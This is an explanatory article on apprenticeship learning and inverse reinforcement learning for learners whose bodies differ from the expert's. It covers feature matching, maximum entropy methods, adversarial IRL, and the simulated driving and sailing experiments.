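# Apprenticeship learning when the learner's body or abilities differ from the expert's

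## What is apprenticeship learning, and why pass on a reward instead of actions?

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a task by observing an expert, usually a person but sometimes another program. It is also called imitation learning or learning from demonstration, and many methods under those names copy the expert's actions directly. In the narrower sense of apprenticeship learning, a program uses the expert's behaviour to infer a rule that scores how well the task is going, and the machine then trains until it scores well.

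Passing on a reward instead of actions matters most when the expert and the learner have different bodies. Someone who drives a small car through town every day could teach a delivery van's computer to keep off the kerb, leave room for cyclists and avoid driving too slowly. The exact moment when that person brakes is much less useful to the van, which is heavier and takes longer to stop.

### The pieces of the problem

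Researchers usually write a task like this as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard definition, and driving supplies an example of each part:

- A set of states S. A state is a snapshot of everything that matters for what happens next: the car's position and speed, the lights, the other traffic.
- A set of actions A, such as turning the wheel or pressing a pedal by some amount.
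- The dynamics T, which give the probability of each next state for a given state and action. Braking on a wet road mostly slows the car and now and then makes it skid.
- A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its face value, so with γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent.
- A reward function R, which gives each state a number. Some authors let the number depend on the action as well.

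(The full definition adds a distribution over starting states.) A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states of the drive, and E is the average over all the ways the drive could go. The best policy is the one with the highest value. Reinforcement learning algorithms search for it, typically by trying actions and tracking the reward that follows.

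All of this assumes that R is given, but R is hard to specify. Abbeel and Ng list what a driver trades off: keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the kerb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They write that although both of them could drive, neither could say with confidence how much weight each item should get. In practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right.

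Each item on that list is a feature, a measurable property of a state, written φ. A common simplification makes the reward a weighted sum, R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s), so only the weights are unknown. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward from behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as reinforcement learning with input and output swapped, since the input is behaviour and the output is a reward that best explains it. Like most of the field, they call the observed agent the expert and the agent inferring the reward the learner.

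The direct alternative is behavioural cloning, which requires no reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), presents it as ordinary supervised learning. Pairs of states and expert actions are collected and used to train a model, such as a neural network, to predict the expert's action in each state.

Cloning has a weakness even when the learner and the expert have identical bodies. A small error puts the car slightly off the expert's line, in a state the expert seldom visited, where the next prediction is likely to be worse, so errors accumulate. One remedy is to let the learner drive and then ask the expert for the right action in the states the learner reached. This works well against accumulating errors but does little when the bodies differ, because the expert still gives the right action for the expert's car.

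Gammelli and colleagues compare the two approaches using the example of a drive across a city. A clone might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but it has no basis for choosing a turn at intersections the expert never reached. A program that infers the expert's reward might find that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which is useful on streets the expert never saw.

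### Three steps, and where the bodies come in

The method then runs as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task.
2. Infer a reward under which that behaviour makes sense.
3. Find the policy that earns the learner the most of that reward.

The learner's body comes in at step 3, which searches for the best policy over the actions the learner has, under the dynamics those actions obey. Nothing in the search refers to the expert's hands or brakes. The main appeal of passing on a reward is that one can keep the MDP's R and replace A and T with the learner's own.

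The expert's body is easier to forget, but it matters at step 2, because judging whether a driver's behaviour makes sense under some reward requires knowing what else the driver could have done and what would have happened. Braking late can point to different rewards in a sports car and a loaded lorry, because the lorry needs more distance to stop. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, he listed a model of the surroundings, including the observed agent's own body, among the things needed to solve it.

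### What can differ between two bodies

Roboticists call an agent's body its embodiment. Mathematically, an embodiment consists of what the agent can sense, which actions it can take and what those actions do. The car and the van can differ in all three, and each difference causes a different problem.

The expert and the learner may sense different things. The driver of a car can look through the rear window, while a van has a steel wall there and perhaps a camera, so a rule such as "pull out when the rear window is clear" has no input. They may also have different actions available. If the car has a clutch and the van doesn't, part of the recording has no counterpart. The same action may have different effects, as when equal pressure on the brake pedal stops one vehicle sooner than the other. This mismatch is harder to notice, because the van can carry out the copied action and it looks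 right, but it is wrong for the van. Finally, the learner may have different physical limits. A van three metres tall can't pass under a bridge with two and a half metres of clearance. Passing on the reward doesn't make the expert's route possible either, but the reward can still be used to rank the detours.

Gammelli and colleagues note that the best policy for the expert may not be the best for a learner with different dynamics, shape or capabilities. In an invented example, the car approaches a stop line at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres an hour, and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 14 metres, so the driver starts braking 15 metres before the line. The loaded van brakes at only 5 metres per second squared and needs 19.6 metres. If it copies "brake at 15 metres", it stops 4.6 metres past the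 line. If it trains on a reward for stopping behind the line, with a small bonus for not dawdling, it will brake at about 20 metres, even though the expert never braked that early.

### The correspondence problem

An obvious fix is for the learner to translate each of the expert's actions into an equivalent action of its own. Deciding which actions are equivalent is difficult, and is known as the correspondence problem.

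In *The Correspondence Problem*, Dautenhahn and Nehaniv (2002) begin with the easy case of two animals of the same species, age and sex. The left arm corresponds to the left arm, the tail to the tail, and picking up a fruit to picking up a fruit of the same type. But in a companion text, *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn find that even similar bodies leave choices about what to match. If a woman facing you raises her left arm, you could imitate her by raising your left arm or, as in a mirror, your right. If she unwraps a chocolate without tearing the paper, there is also the question of whether you are still imitating her if you tear it.

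They then formally define a correspondence between two agents as a relation Φ that pairs states of one with states of the other, and a relation Ψ that pairs sequences of actions. If state x is paired with state y, and action sequence s with sequence t, then the state that s leads to from x must be paired with the state that t leads to from y. Ψ pairs sequences because the learner may need several movements to match one of the expert's. When the two have different numbers of joints, there is no simple one-to-one pairing of actions, though a robot may still manage a recognisable wave. The correspondence can also be partial, so a robot without legs can still have a good one for arms. In experiments by Louis Herman, which Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe, dolphins imitated people quite well using a correspondence that paired human legs with the dolphin's tail.

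Many correspondences will satisfy the formal condition, so someone has to choose an error measure to rate how good a match is. If the measure compares only actions, the result is mimicry. If it compares only states, the imitator can use any actions that reach them. If it compares only the final state, the imitator can also take any route to it.

Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn tested this in *Do as I Do* with simulated robot arms in a flat workspace with no physics. A demonstrator arm with three joints folded up and unfolded again, and arms with two, three or four joints tried to imitate it. The error was the distance between the tips of the two arms. The imitators started with random changes to their joint angles and built up a library of the movements that worked. The arms with three and four joints did about equally well, and the arm with two joints did somewhat worse. When only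 the final position counted, one imitator found a solution it hadn't been shown, folding clockwise instead of counter-clockwise and still bringing its tip to a valid position.

These are early results from a toy set-up, but scoring the tip of the arm and ignoring the joints is already close to using a reward. Part of the correspondence problem remains, now for features instead of actions, because someone still has to pick properties that both bodies have and that mean the same thing for both. For a car and a van, distance to the stop line is a safe choice, unlike pressure on the brake pedal.

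### From a swinging pendulum to a general claim

Researchers had already transferred a reward from a human to a robot before Russell posed his problem. *Learning tasks from a single demonstration* (Atkeson and Schaal, 1997) describes a robot arm of roughly human form whose task was to swing a hanging pendulum up. A person demonstrated the task once while a computer vision system tracked features that the experimenters had chosen beforehand, such as the angle of the pendulum, as Davies (2000) notes in a summary of the work. The robot took its reward from the demonstration and learned a model of the task from its own repeated attempts. A planner then used the reward and the model to compute movements.

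The learner's dynamics therefore came from the learner, as the three-step scheme requires. A second paper by Atkeson and Schaal, *Robot learning from demonstration* (1997), lists as its first lesson that simply mimicking the person's motions was not adequate for the task. Planning with the reward and the learned model was adequate, and it let the robot learn quickly. This is evidence for passing on something other than movements, but it comes from one task and one pair of similar bodies.

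According to Abbeel and Ng, the reward penalised squared deviation from the demonstrated path. The designers fixed this form in advance, so the demonstrator supplied only the path. Abbeel and Ng object that this works only when the task is to follow the path. Motorway traffic is different on every drive, so a car that retraced an earlier one would crash.

In 1998 Russell posed a more demanding problem, which was to recover whatever reward the observed agent is optimising. Arora and Doshi also credit him with the argument that a reward is inherently more transferable than a policy. Even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier dynamics, can make a learned policy useless, with no straightforward way to revise it, whereas the reward still applies. According to Arora and Doshi, the learner can use the reward unchanged if it shares the expert's environment and goals. If these differ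 mildly, for instance because the learner meets some additional states, the reward is still a useful basis, but someone has to extend it to the new states. The argument doesn't settle whether the difference between a two-fingered gripper and a human hand counts as mild.

Andrew Ng and Russell produced the first algorithms two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They started by characterising all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. For a finite set of states, The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the condition as

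(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P₁ is the table of transition probabilities under the expert's action, Pₐ is the same table under some other action, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state if the expert carries on as before. The inequality therefore means that switching to another action in any state would not lead, on average, to states with higher value.

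A reward of zero everywhere passes this test for any policy, so behaviour alone can never determine which reward is right. Both P's also describe the expert's body. In the stop-line example, one possible reward favours stopping behind the line without dawdling, while another favours driving at full speed until 15 metres before the line and then slowing down. Both can explain the car driver's behaviour. A van trained on the first reward will stop behind the line, but one trained on the second will overshoot, just as it would if it had copied the driver's pedal movements.

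The Gradient also quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, which researchers have repeated ever since. Abbeel and Ng used it in 2004 to justify learning a reward rather than a policy. They presented it as a presupposition on which all of reinforcement learning rests, not as a finding. Their theorems and experiments keep the expert and learner in the same MDP, with the same actions and effects, so they did not test whether the reward transfers.

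## How is a reward recovered from demonstrations and turned into behaviour?

In 2004 Abbeel and Ng introduced an algorithm that looks for a policy that does about as well as the expert whatever the expert's reward weights are. It therefore doesn't need to identify which of the many possible rewards is the right one.

### Totals instead of actions

The reward is again a weighted sum of features, now written R(s) = w·φ(s) for short. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. With this reward, the weights come out in front of the average in the formula for a policy's value:

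V(π) = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature under the policy. Suppose a feature is 1 when a car is in the slow lane and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The feature's total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for a car that never leaves the slow lane, and 2.71 for a car that leaves after three steps and stays out.

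The expert's feature expectations, μ_E, come from summing the discounted features along each demonstration and averaging over the demonstrations. This calculation uses only the sequence of states, not the driver's pedal movements.

Now suppose the learner finds a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Then for any allowed weights w:

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1·ε = ε

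The middle step holds because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The last step holds because weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a vector of length at most 1. So the learner's value is within ε of the expert's under every allowed w, including the expert's own unknown w.

### The search

What remains is to find such a policy, and the algorithm does so in a loop:

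1. Start with any policy π₀ and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. The margin t is the expert's lead over the best of those policies.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ.
5. Compute that policy's feature expectations, add the policy to the list and go back to step 2.

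Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning. It produces a guess, w, at what the expert cares about, chosen so that the expert's behaviour scores higher than all of the learner's attempts. Step 4 then trains a policy to score as high as possible under w. If a policy can score well without behaving like the expert, training will find it, and the next guess has to score that policy below the expert. Step 2 solves the same problem as a support vector machine that separates two classes of points by the widest possible gap, with the expert alone in one class.

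When the loop stops, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert for any given w, but which one depends on w. A person can look through the list and pick a policy that behaves acceptably. Alternatively, the learner can mix the policies by drawing one at random, with fixed probabilities, before it starts and following it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of the individual policies' feature expectations, weighted by these probabilities. If the probabilities are chosen to bring this average as close as possible to μ_E, the bound applies to the mixture.

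A single policy can have the same feature expectations as the mixture, so the coin toss at the start isn't essential. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula from earlier work for constructing this policy. In each state, the policy takes each action in proportion to how often the mixture would have taken it there.

### A worked example

Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the projection method, which can be done by hand. It keeps track of a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture. The weights are the arrow from that point to the expert, w = μ_E − μ̄. (The arrow can be longer than 1, but its length has no effect on which policy is best.) After training, μ̄ moves along the straight line towards the new policy's feature expectations and stops at the point nearest to μ_E. If the new policy has feature expectations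 μ, the fraction of the line that it covers is

α = (μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / (μ − μ̄)·(μ − μ̄).

An invented motorway example has two features, being in the slow lane and keeping a safe gap, and three available policies. Policy A tailgates in the middle lane and has feature expectations of (0, 0). Policy B tailgates in the slow lane and has (4, 0). Policy C keeps a safe gap in the middle lane and has (0, 3). The expert's feature expectations are (2, 1). The search starts from A, whose feature expectations are √5, or about 2.24, from the expert's.

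In the first round, w is (2, 1) − (0, 0) = (2, 1). Under these weights A scores 0, B scores 2 × 4 = 8 and C scores 1 × 3 = 3, so training returns B. The fraction α is 8/16, or one half, and μ̄ moves to (2, 0), a distance of 1 from the expert. The mixture now matches the expert on the slow lane but has no safe gap, so the second round's weights are (0, 1) and training returns C.

| Round | Weights w | Scores of A, B, C | Policy chosen | Mixture afterwards | Distance to expert |
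|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0, 8, 3 | B | (2, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0, 0, 3 | C | (1.54, 0.69) | 0.55 |
| 3 | (0.46, 0.31) | 0, 1.85, 0.92 | B | (1.89, 0.59) | 0.42 |

After the second round, the learner drives like A on 38 per cent of trips, like B on another 38 per cent and like C on 23 per cent. Driving like A on a sixth of trips, B on half and C on a third would give a perfect match. The first version of the algorithm would find this mix at this point because it considers all three policies at once. The projection method approaches it slowly because it can reduce A's share only by adding more of B and C.

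Zahavy and colleagues show that the projection method is, apart from a small modification, an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, a general optimisation technique from 1956. They could therefore use a known improvement to Frank–Wolfe, the "away step", which directly reduces the weight on a policy that moves the mixture in the wrong direction. In the example, an away step from A in round 3 would cut the distance from 0.55 to 0.09. With away steps, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), whereas the guaranteed limit on rounds for the plain method grows roughly with 1/ε².

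### How many rounds, and how many demonstrations?

Abbeel and Ng prove two theorems, which hold for both versions. The first limits the number of rounds. With k features, the loop stops after at most

n = O( k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where the O means "up to a constant factor". The proof shows that as long as the mixture is further than ε from the expert, every round shrinks the distance by at least a fixed proportion. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire later recast the problem as a game between a player who picks rewards and one who picks policies. According to Zahavy and colleagues, this improved the bound by a factor of about k.

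The second theorem deals with the fact that μ_E is only an estimate from a limited number of demonstrations. To come within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. Half of the permitted error goes to the estimate of μ_E and the other half to the stopping rule. The number of states appears in neither formula, so a large road network needs no more demonstrations than a small one if the same few features describe both. If the features don't quite capture the expert's reward, the learner's shortfall grows only in proportion to the largest error that they make in any state.

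The second bound is very conservative. For 64 features, γ = 0.99, an error of a tenth of the highest possible value and 95 per cent confidence, it gives about 100,000 demonstrations.

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm in a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. They gave a few regions a random positive reward. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30 per cent of attempts resulted in a random move instead. The two versions of the algorithm approached the expert's behaviour at similar speeds, with the projection method slightly faster.

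A further experiment varied the number of demonstrations and compared apprenticeship learning with three ways of copying actions. One repeated the expert's action in any state the expert had visited and acted at random elsewhere. The other two summarised the expert's actions within each region, as frequencies or by majority vote, and were too coarse to ever reach the expert's level. Apprenticeship learning approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed. Giving it a list of the regions that had any reward reduced the number of demonstrations further.

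The comparison somewhat favours learning a reward, because the algorithm could use an exact solver with a model of how the grid worked, which the copying methods could not use. It is still fair evidence that learning a few reward weights takes less data than learning an action for each of 16,384 cells.

### The expert's performance without the expert's reward

The weights in the worked example went from (2, 1) to (0, 1) to (0.46, 0.31). Each set describes only what the mixture still lacks compared with the expert, so the weights are not converging on the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward and that its guarantee depends only on matching the features.

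In the example there is no sensible reward to recover. The expert does at least as well as A only if 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0, at least as well as B only if w₂ ≥ 2w₁, and at least as well as C only if w₁ ≥ w₂. Only w = (0, 0) meets all three conditions. If the expert was trying to maximise a weighted sum of these two features, the expert must have done so imperfectly, but the algorithm still matches the expert's performance.

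If the learner has the expert's body, the mixture is all it needs. Running it under the same dynamics gives the learner nearly the same totals as the expert, and so nearly the same reward, whatever the true weights are.

The argument has gaps when the learner's body differs from the expert's. The same policies may collect different totals with the new body. One could repeat the whole search with that body, and the bound would still hold if the learner matched the expert's totals. But the first theorem assumes that some mixture of policies can reach those totals, and there may be no such mixture for a slower or clumsier body.

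The remaining option is to keep the weights and train the new body on them, which the theorems don't cover. If the expert's true weights are (0.7, 0.3), the car's mixture after round 2 earns 1.28 and the expert earns 1.70, so the gap of 0.42 is within the bound of 0.55. But if a van has only two policies, with feature expectations (3, 0) and (0, 1), and is trained on the weights from that round, (0, 1), it will choose the second policy. Under the true weights, that policy earns 0.3, while the first would have earned 2.1.

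Giving the learner the expert's actual reward would be safer, but inverse reinforcement learning is ambiguous because many rewards fit the same demonstrations. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) point out in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any constant reward, including zero, fits any behaviour, since every policy then does equally well. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, also leaves the best policy unchanged. Other candidates differ in substance but agree on the states the expert visited. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, preferred the reward that most separates the observed policy from its rivals. They called this a heuristic, and the expert's real reward may not have that property.

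The ambiguity also affects how researchers measure success. Arora and Doshi advise against comparing a recovered reward with the true one number by number, since two rewards can look different and produce the same behaviour. Two rewards that agree almost everywhere can also produce very different behaviour. Arora and Doshi recommend training a policy on the recovered reward and measuring how much value that policy loses under the true reward. Researchers can do this only in tests where they know the true reward, and the result applies to the dynamics they tested.

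### Maximum entropy and imperfect experts

Matching features is also ambiguous. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues observe in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that many policies, and many mixtures of policies, can collect the same feature totals, and that the 2004 algorithm gives no basis for choosing among them. The choice can matter, as with the motorway mixture, which comes close to the expert's averages but tailgates in the middle lane on more than a third of its trips.

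Their remedy is to choose the behaviour that matches the expert's totals and is otherwise as non-committal as possible. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread, so they take the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those with the right totals. When actions have certain effects, it has the form

P(ζ) = exp(w·f_ζ) / Z(w).

Here ζ is a path, f_ζ is the sum of the features along it, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

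The learner chooses the weights w that make the recorded paths most probable. The slope of the log probability is the expert's feature totals minus the totals expected under the model. If the expert spends more time in the slow lane than the model predicts, the weight on the slow lane goes up. The search ends when the totals match, so the 2004 guarantee still applies. When each action has only one possible outcome, there are also no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

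The formula also allows for mistakes. Suppose a driver has two routes home that differ only by one extra left turn, and avoids the turn on three trips out of four. No reward makes this mix of routes strictly better than always taking one of them. Under the formula, odds of three to one mean a difference in reward of ln 3, so the extra turn gets a weight of about −1.1. The trips that include the turn bring this weight closer to zero, but the formula still gives an estimate.

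Maximum margin planning, an earlier extension of Abbeel and Ng's approach, tolerates imperfect experts in another way. Gammelli and colleagues explain that it lets the expert fall short of the required margin, with a penalty for doing so. The original version can end up with zero weights in such cases, as it would on the motorway.

Maximum entropy assumes that experts make a mistake less often the more reward it loses them. A driver who doesn't know about a shortcut will therefore look like one who dislikes it. Some of the basic ambiguity about the reward also remains. If all paths have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every state doesn't change the paths' probabilities.

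Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They described the network's more than 300,000 road segments with 22 features, such as road type, speed and kind of turn. They learned one set of weights from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from their starts and destinations. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 75.3 per cent for maximum margin planning and 72.4 per cent for choosing the fastest route. The gains are modest, but they come from real and inconsistent drivers, and the same weights worked for destinations all over the city. The study tested only route prediction, not a learner's driving.

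When actions have uncertain effects, the formula must include a factor for the probability of each transition. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that holds if this randomness has little influence on behaviour. A later refinement, maximum causal entropy, handles the randomness properly. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

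All of these versions require a model of the dynamics, and a poor one can distort the recovered reward. Boularias and colleagues show this in a 50-by-50 grid where the only positive reward was at a goal in one corner. Maximum entropy used an inaccurate estimate of the dynamics, made from sampled movements, and missed the high reward at the goal. Their own method needs no model. It samples movements under any convenient policy and reweights them to approximate those the formula requires. After ten sampled trajectories, it had found a reward similar to the expert's. They trained every final policy with the correct dynamics, so the failure must lie in the recovered reward.

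### From chosen features to neural networks

The methods described so far require a person to choose the features. Neural networks removed that step by computing the reward directly from the state. In guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2016, a network supplies the cost (a reward with its sign reversed). Training alternates between the cost and the policy and estimates Z by sampling, according to *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026). Adversarial methods add a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's while the policy trains to make them indistinguishable. The best known, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), is a way to obtain a policy, so the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) keeps it separate from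 inverse reinforcement learning. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Justin Fu and colleagues, produces a reward. If D is the discriminator's probability that a step came from the expert, the reward is log D − log(1 − D), according to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026). A step equally likely to have come from the expert or the learner therefore gets a reward of zero. AIRL also splits this quantity into a reward for the state and a shaping term that leaves the best policy unchanged. The split is intended to keep the dynamics out of the reward.

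GAIL and AIRL were still standard baselines in 2025 and 2026, alongside behavioural cloning. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (2025) includes cloning and GAIL among its six benchmark methods, and *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) adds direct supervision from the expert's actions to AIRL, which makes learning faster and steadier than with plain AIRL. Adversarial training is often unstable, but non-adversarial methods can also perform poorly. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), IQ-Learn, a leading non-adversarial method, failed to beat simple cloning on three of four simulated walking and running tasks. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) finds that adversarial methods need fewer demonstrations than cloning when the set of possible rewards is highly structured. A short list of well-chosen features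 provides that structure, so giving up hand-chosen features increases the number of demonstrations needed.

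## What did the simulated driving and sailing experiments show?

After the grid test, Abbeel and Ng tried their algorithm on a simulated motorway with a person driving. The simulated car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour), faster than every other car. The driver has five actions: steering into the left, middle or right lane, and driving off the road along its left or right side. The car can't brake, so leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash.

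The reward has 15 features. Five record which lane the car is in, counting the ground on each side of the road as a lane. The other ten record the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, in steps of one car length, where zero means a collision.

### Five driving styles

One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous:

- Nice: avoid collisions above all, then prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to leaving the road.
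- Nasty: hit as many cars as possible.
- Right-lane nice: stay in the right lane and leave the road only to avoid hitting a car.
- Right-lane nasty: drive off the road on the right and come back to hit cars in the right lane.
- Middle lane: stay in the middle and ignore all other cars, which means running into those in the way.

The simulator recorded ten snapshots a second, so each two-minute demonstration has 1,200. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, solving a simplified version of the driving problem in every round. A person then looked through the resulting policies and picked one.

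Abbeel and Ng report that the chosen policy visibly reproduced the demonstrated style in all five cases. The table below shows the percentage of time the expert and the learner spent in collision and in the right lane, and two of the weights in the reward that produced the learner's policy.

| Style | In collision: expert / learner | In right lane: expert / learner | Weight on collisions | Weight on right lane |
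|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0 / 0.01 | 59.8 / 60.4 | −0.077 | 0.032 |
| Nasty | 11.7 / 13.3 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0.234 | 0.058 |
| Right-lane nice | 0 / 0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | −0.106 | 0.093 |
| Right-lane nasty | 6.0 / 5.7 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 0.108 | 0.059 |
| Middle lane | 6.0 / 5.4 | 0 / 0 | 0.009 | −0.510 |

The expert spent 6 per cent of the time in collision in both of the last two styles, but the right-lane nasty driver swerves to hit cars, while the middle-lane driver just doesn't avoid them. The recovered rewards reflect this difference. Collisions have a larger weight than any lane in the right-lane nasty style, but a weight close to zero in the middle-lane style, where being in the middle lane has a weight of 0.813.

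Other weights match the intended driving style less well. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left, but the two lanes have almost identical weights, 0.0078 and 0.0077. Abbeel and Ng claim only that the weights generally make intuitive sense.

The researchers couldn't score the learner on the expert's true reward because nobody had written one down. The driver just had an instruction in mind, such as hitting as many cars as possible. In the grid experiment the researchers had generated the reward themselves, but here they could only compare feature totals and watch the videos. Because a person chose which policy to keep, the experiment shows only that 30 rounds produced at least one policy that looked right for each style. That is still a lot to get from two minutes of driving, given that the paper's very conservative bound would require thousands of demonstrations.

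### Sailing across a small lake

The sailing experiment does have a known reward. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012; first presented in 2007) uses a problem from Robert Vanderbei of Princeton, in which a boat has to get from one point on a lake to another as quickly as possible.

Princeton University's *Final Project* (2000), a programming assignment, sets out the rules of the sailing problem. The lake is a grid of waypoints, and at each one the skipper chooses a leg in one of eight compass directions. The wind also blows from one of eight directions. It stays constant during a leg and may then shift at random, but the skipper knows the new direction before choosing the next leg. The time a leg takes depends on the angle between the boat and the wind. Changing tack, which means turning the boat so that the wind comes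 from its other side, adds a delay.

The reward is the negative of these times. In Neu and Szepesvári's version, a leg takes 1 unit of time with the wind directly behind, 2 with the wind diagonally behind, 3 with the wind from the side and 4 when sailing diagonally against it. Sailing straight into the wind takes 100,000, which in effect forbids it. Changing tack adds 3. Under the Princeton rules, a diagonal leg also takes √2 times as long as a straight one because it covers more distance.

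If the destination is two waypoints due north and the wind keeps blowing from the north, sailing straight there costs 200,000. Going north-east and then north-west costs 4√2 for each leg plus 3 for the change of tack, or about 14.3. A learner that observes many such choices has to infer the six weights behind them.

### Adjusting the reward until the actions match

The 2004 algorithm compares the feature totals that the expert and the learner collect. Neu and Szepesvári compare their actions, as behavioural cloning does, but the learner's actions still come from a reward. Their method repeats four steps:

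1. Take the current weights w and compute Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards.
2. Turn these values into a policy in which better actions are more likely: π(a|s) is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). A larger β makes the best action more dominant.
3. Measure the error J, the sum over states and actions of μ(s)·(π(a|s) − π_E(a|s))². Here π_E is the expert's policy and μ(s) is how often the expert visits state s.
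4. Change the weights in a direction that reduces J.

Unlike cloning, this also covers states that the expert avoided, because step 1 computes values everywhere.

Step 4 requires calculating how much each Q changes when a weight changes. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the slope of Q(s, a) with respect to a weight is the discounted total of that weight's feature after taking action a in state s. The slope is not well defined at weights where two actions tie for best and a small change flips the choice, but Neu and Szepesvári prove that such weights are rare enough to ignore (they form a set of measure zero).

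Changing the weights by following the ordinary gradient, the direction in which J falls fastest for a given change in w, makes progress depend on the features' units. If a designer records a distance in kilometres instead of metres, the feature's values become a thousand times smaller, and its weight has to be a thousand times larger to give the same reward. The slope of J with respect to that weight also becomes a thousand times smaller, so with the same step size the reward changes a million times more slowly.

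The natural gradient avoids this by measuring the size of a step by how much the policy changes. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of h′ᵀh′, where h′ is the table of slopes of the action probabilities with respect to the weights. Some weight changes don't affect the policy, so the method uses a generalised inverse, which ignores them. The factors of a thousand then cancel, and with small enough steps the policy improves along the same path in either unit.

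### How it compared with the 2004 algorithm

Neu and Szepesvári compared the methods in a 10-by-10 grid with five randomly constructed features and ten demonstrations of 100 steps each. They also made the features worse in two ways. In the "transformed" condition, they mixed the features together using a random matrix, so the true reward was still a weighted sum of the features. In the "perturbed" condition, they added random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum, so no weighted sum matched the true reward exactly. The table gives the average error J, where zero means the learner acts exactly like the expert. RPROP is a standard rule that adapts the step size for each weight separately.

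| Features | Natural gradient | RPROP | Ordinary gradient | 2004 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Transformed | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| Perturbed | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

If each policy always takes the same action in a given state, a complete mismatch gives an error of 2. An error of 0.2473 therefore means a wrong action about one time in eight, and 0.0163 about one time in 120.

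The perturbed row is the most useful in practice, since designers rarely know exactly the right features. The natural gradient does far better there than the 2004 algorithm. The transformed row is weaker evidence because the rise in the 2004 algorithm's average error, from 0.047 to 0.070, is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.148 in its results with the original features.

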